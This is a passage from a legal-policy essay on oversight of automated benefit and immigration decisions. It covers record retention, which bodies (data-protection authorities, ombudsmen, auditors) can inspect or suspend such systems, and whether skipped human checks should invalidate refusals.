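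All these routes fail if the agency has deleted the records. According to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, the Canadian government admitted in *Ocran* (2022) that it had not kept the Chinook spreadsheets, and the court did not decide the issue. In *Mehrara*, Justice Battista warned that systematic deletion may not be best practice. The EU's AI Act will require agencies to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, so someone who learns of her fraud score a year later may find that the logs are gone. The Act also does not expressly require most logs to record what an officer opened.

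Courts could go further without new legislation by dropping the presumption only for agencies that delete their records. The claimant would still have to give some reason for doubt, such as a payslip that the refusal does not account for. The agency would then have to show that somebody had considered it. This seems fair, because only the agency can create the evidence, and keeping a log costs little.

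### Who can inspect a system, and who can stop it

An individual case may never expose a habit of approving everything. Someone who can examine 300 files has a much better chance.

| Body | Power to inspect | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|
| Data-protection authority in the EU or UK | Can demand information and examine records and equipment on site | Yes, if the use of personal data is unlawful |
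| Market surveillance authority under the EU AI Act | Can obtain documents and training data, and source code as a last resort | Yes, for listed uses once the duties apply |
| Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman | Can compel officials to produce documents and answer questions | No, it makes recommendations |
| National auditor | Can usually compel documents and compare a whole programme's costs and results | No, it reports to the legislature |
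| Ontario's privacy commissioner | Can investigate how institutions handle personal information | Can order an end to unlawful collection of that information, but has no role under the AI sections of the 2024 Act |

The power to stop a system belongs mainly to bodies that enforce a particular law. A data-protection authority that finds that human reviews take 53 seconds could treat the decisions as solely automated and order the agency to stop making them. It could act on a program's inaccuracy only if that inaccuracy also broke data-protection law. An auditor can pursue bad results that break no law, but has to persuade legislators to act on them.

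Ombudsmen are often best placed to understand what happened to a person because they start from complaints, but governments may not adopt their recommendations. When Australia's Ombudsman recommended that aged care assessors be able to override the algorithm, the government preferred a narrower arrangement. Powers to compel evidence also have limits when officials mislead an investigator, as they did over Robodebt.

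Legislators could combine these strengths by letting an ombudsman or auditor refer a system to a regulator with the power to suspend it. For a benefits agency, the regulator should be able to suspend only refusals, because stopping the whole program could also stop payments to thousands of people whose claims nobody disputes.

### Should a missing check make the decision invalid?

The best argument for invalidity is that it lets the person who cares most about the result enforce the duty. A regulator may supervise hundreds of agencies and never look at this one, but the claimant has lost her income and has every reason to complain. Agencies would also take the duty more seriously if neglecting it meant doing the work again.

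But most of the decisions may be right. In the earlier example, the program proposes 1,000 refusals a month, of which 100 are wrong. If the agency skipped the check for a month and every refusal became invalid, officers would spend 200 hours reopening them, and 900 people would get the same answer. If it skipped the check for two years, its three officers would need more than 11 months to reopen 24,000 refusals, while new claimants waited. Invalidating payments would be worse, because people who had done nothing wrong might have to return money they had spent.

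A court could avoid some of this by upholding any decision that would have been the same with a proper check. English courts must already refuse a remedy, with a narrow exception, if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different. But *Loomis* shows how easily such a test can excuse the breach. The official who skipped the check, or her agency, will usually say that the decision would have been the same. The claimant can hardly disprove this, because the evidence a proper check might have produced does not exist.

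A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. Payments would stand, but a person who received less than she asked for could have the decision set aside if she requested it within a fixed period after learning that the check was missing. An officer would then decide her claim afresh. Trivial faults would not be grounds for setting a decision aside. If 200 of the 1,000 people asked and each claim took 12 minutes, the work would take 40 hours.

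Even this rule could make matters worse if a signature were enough to satisfy it. An agency that feared invalid decisions would have an officer sign every refusal, and the claimant would again have to prove that the officer had not reviewed the claim. The rule should therefore require a record, made at the time, of which documents the officer opened and why she agreed with the program. An agency that could not produce that record would have to decide the claim again.
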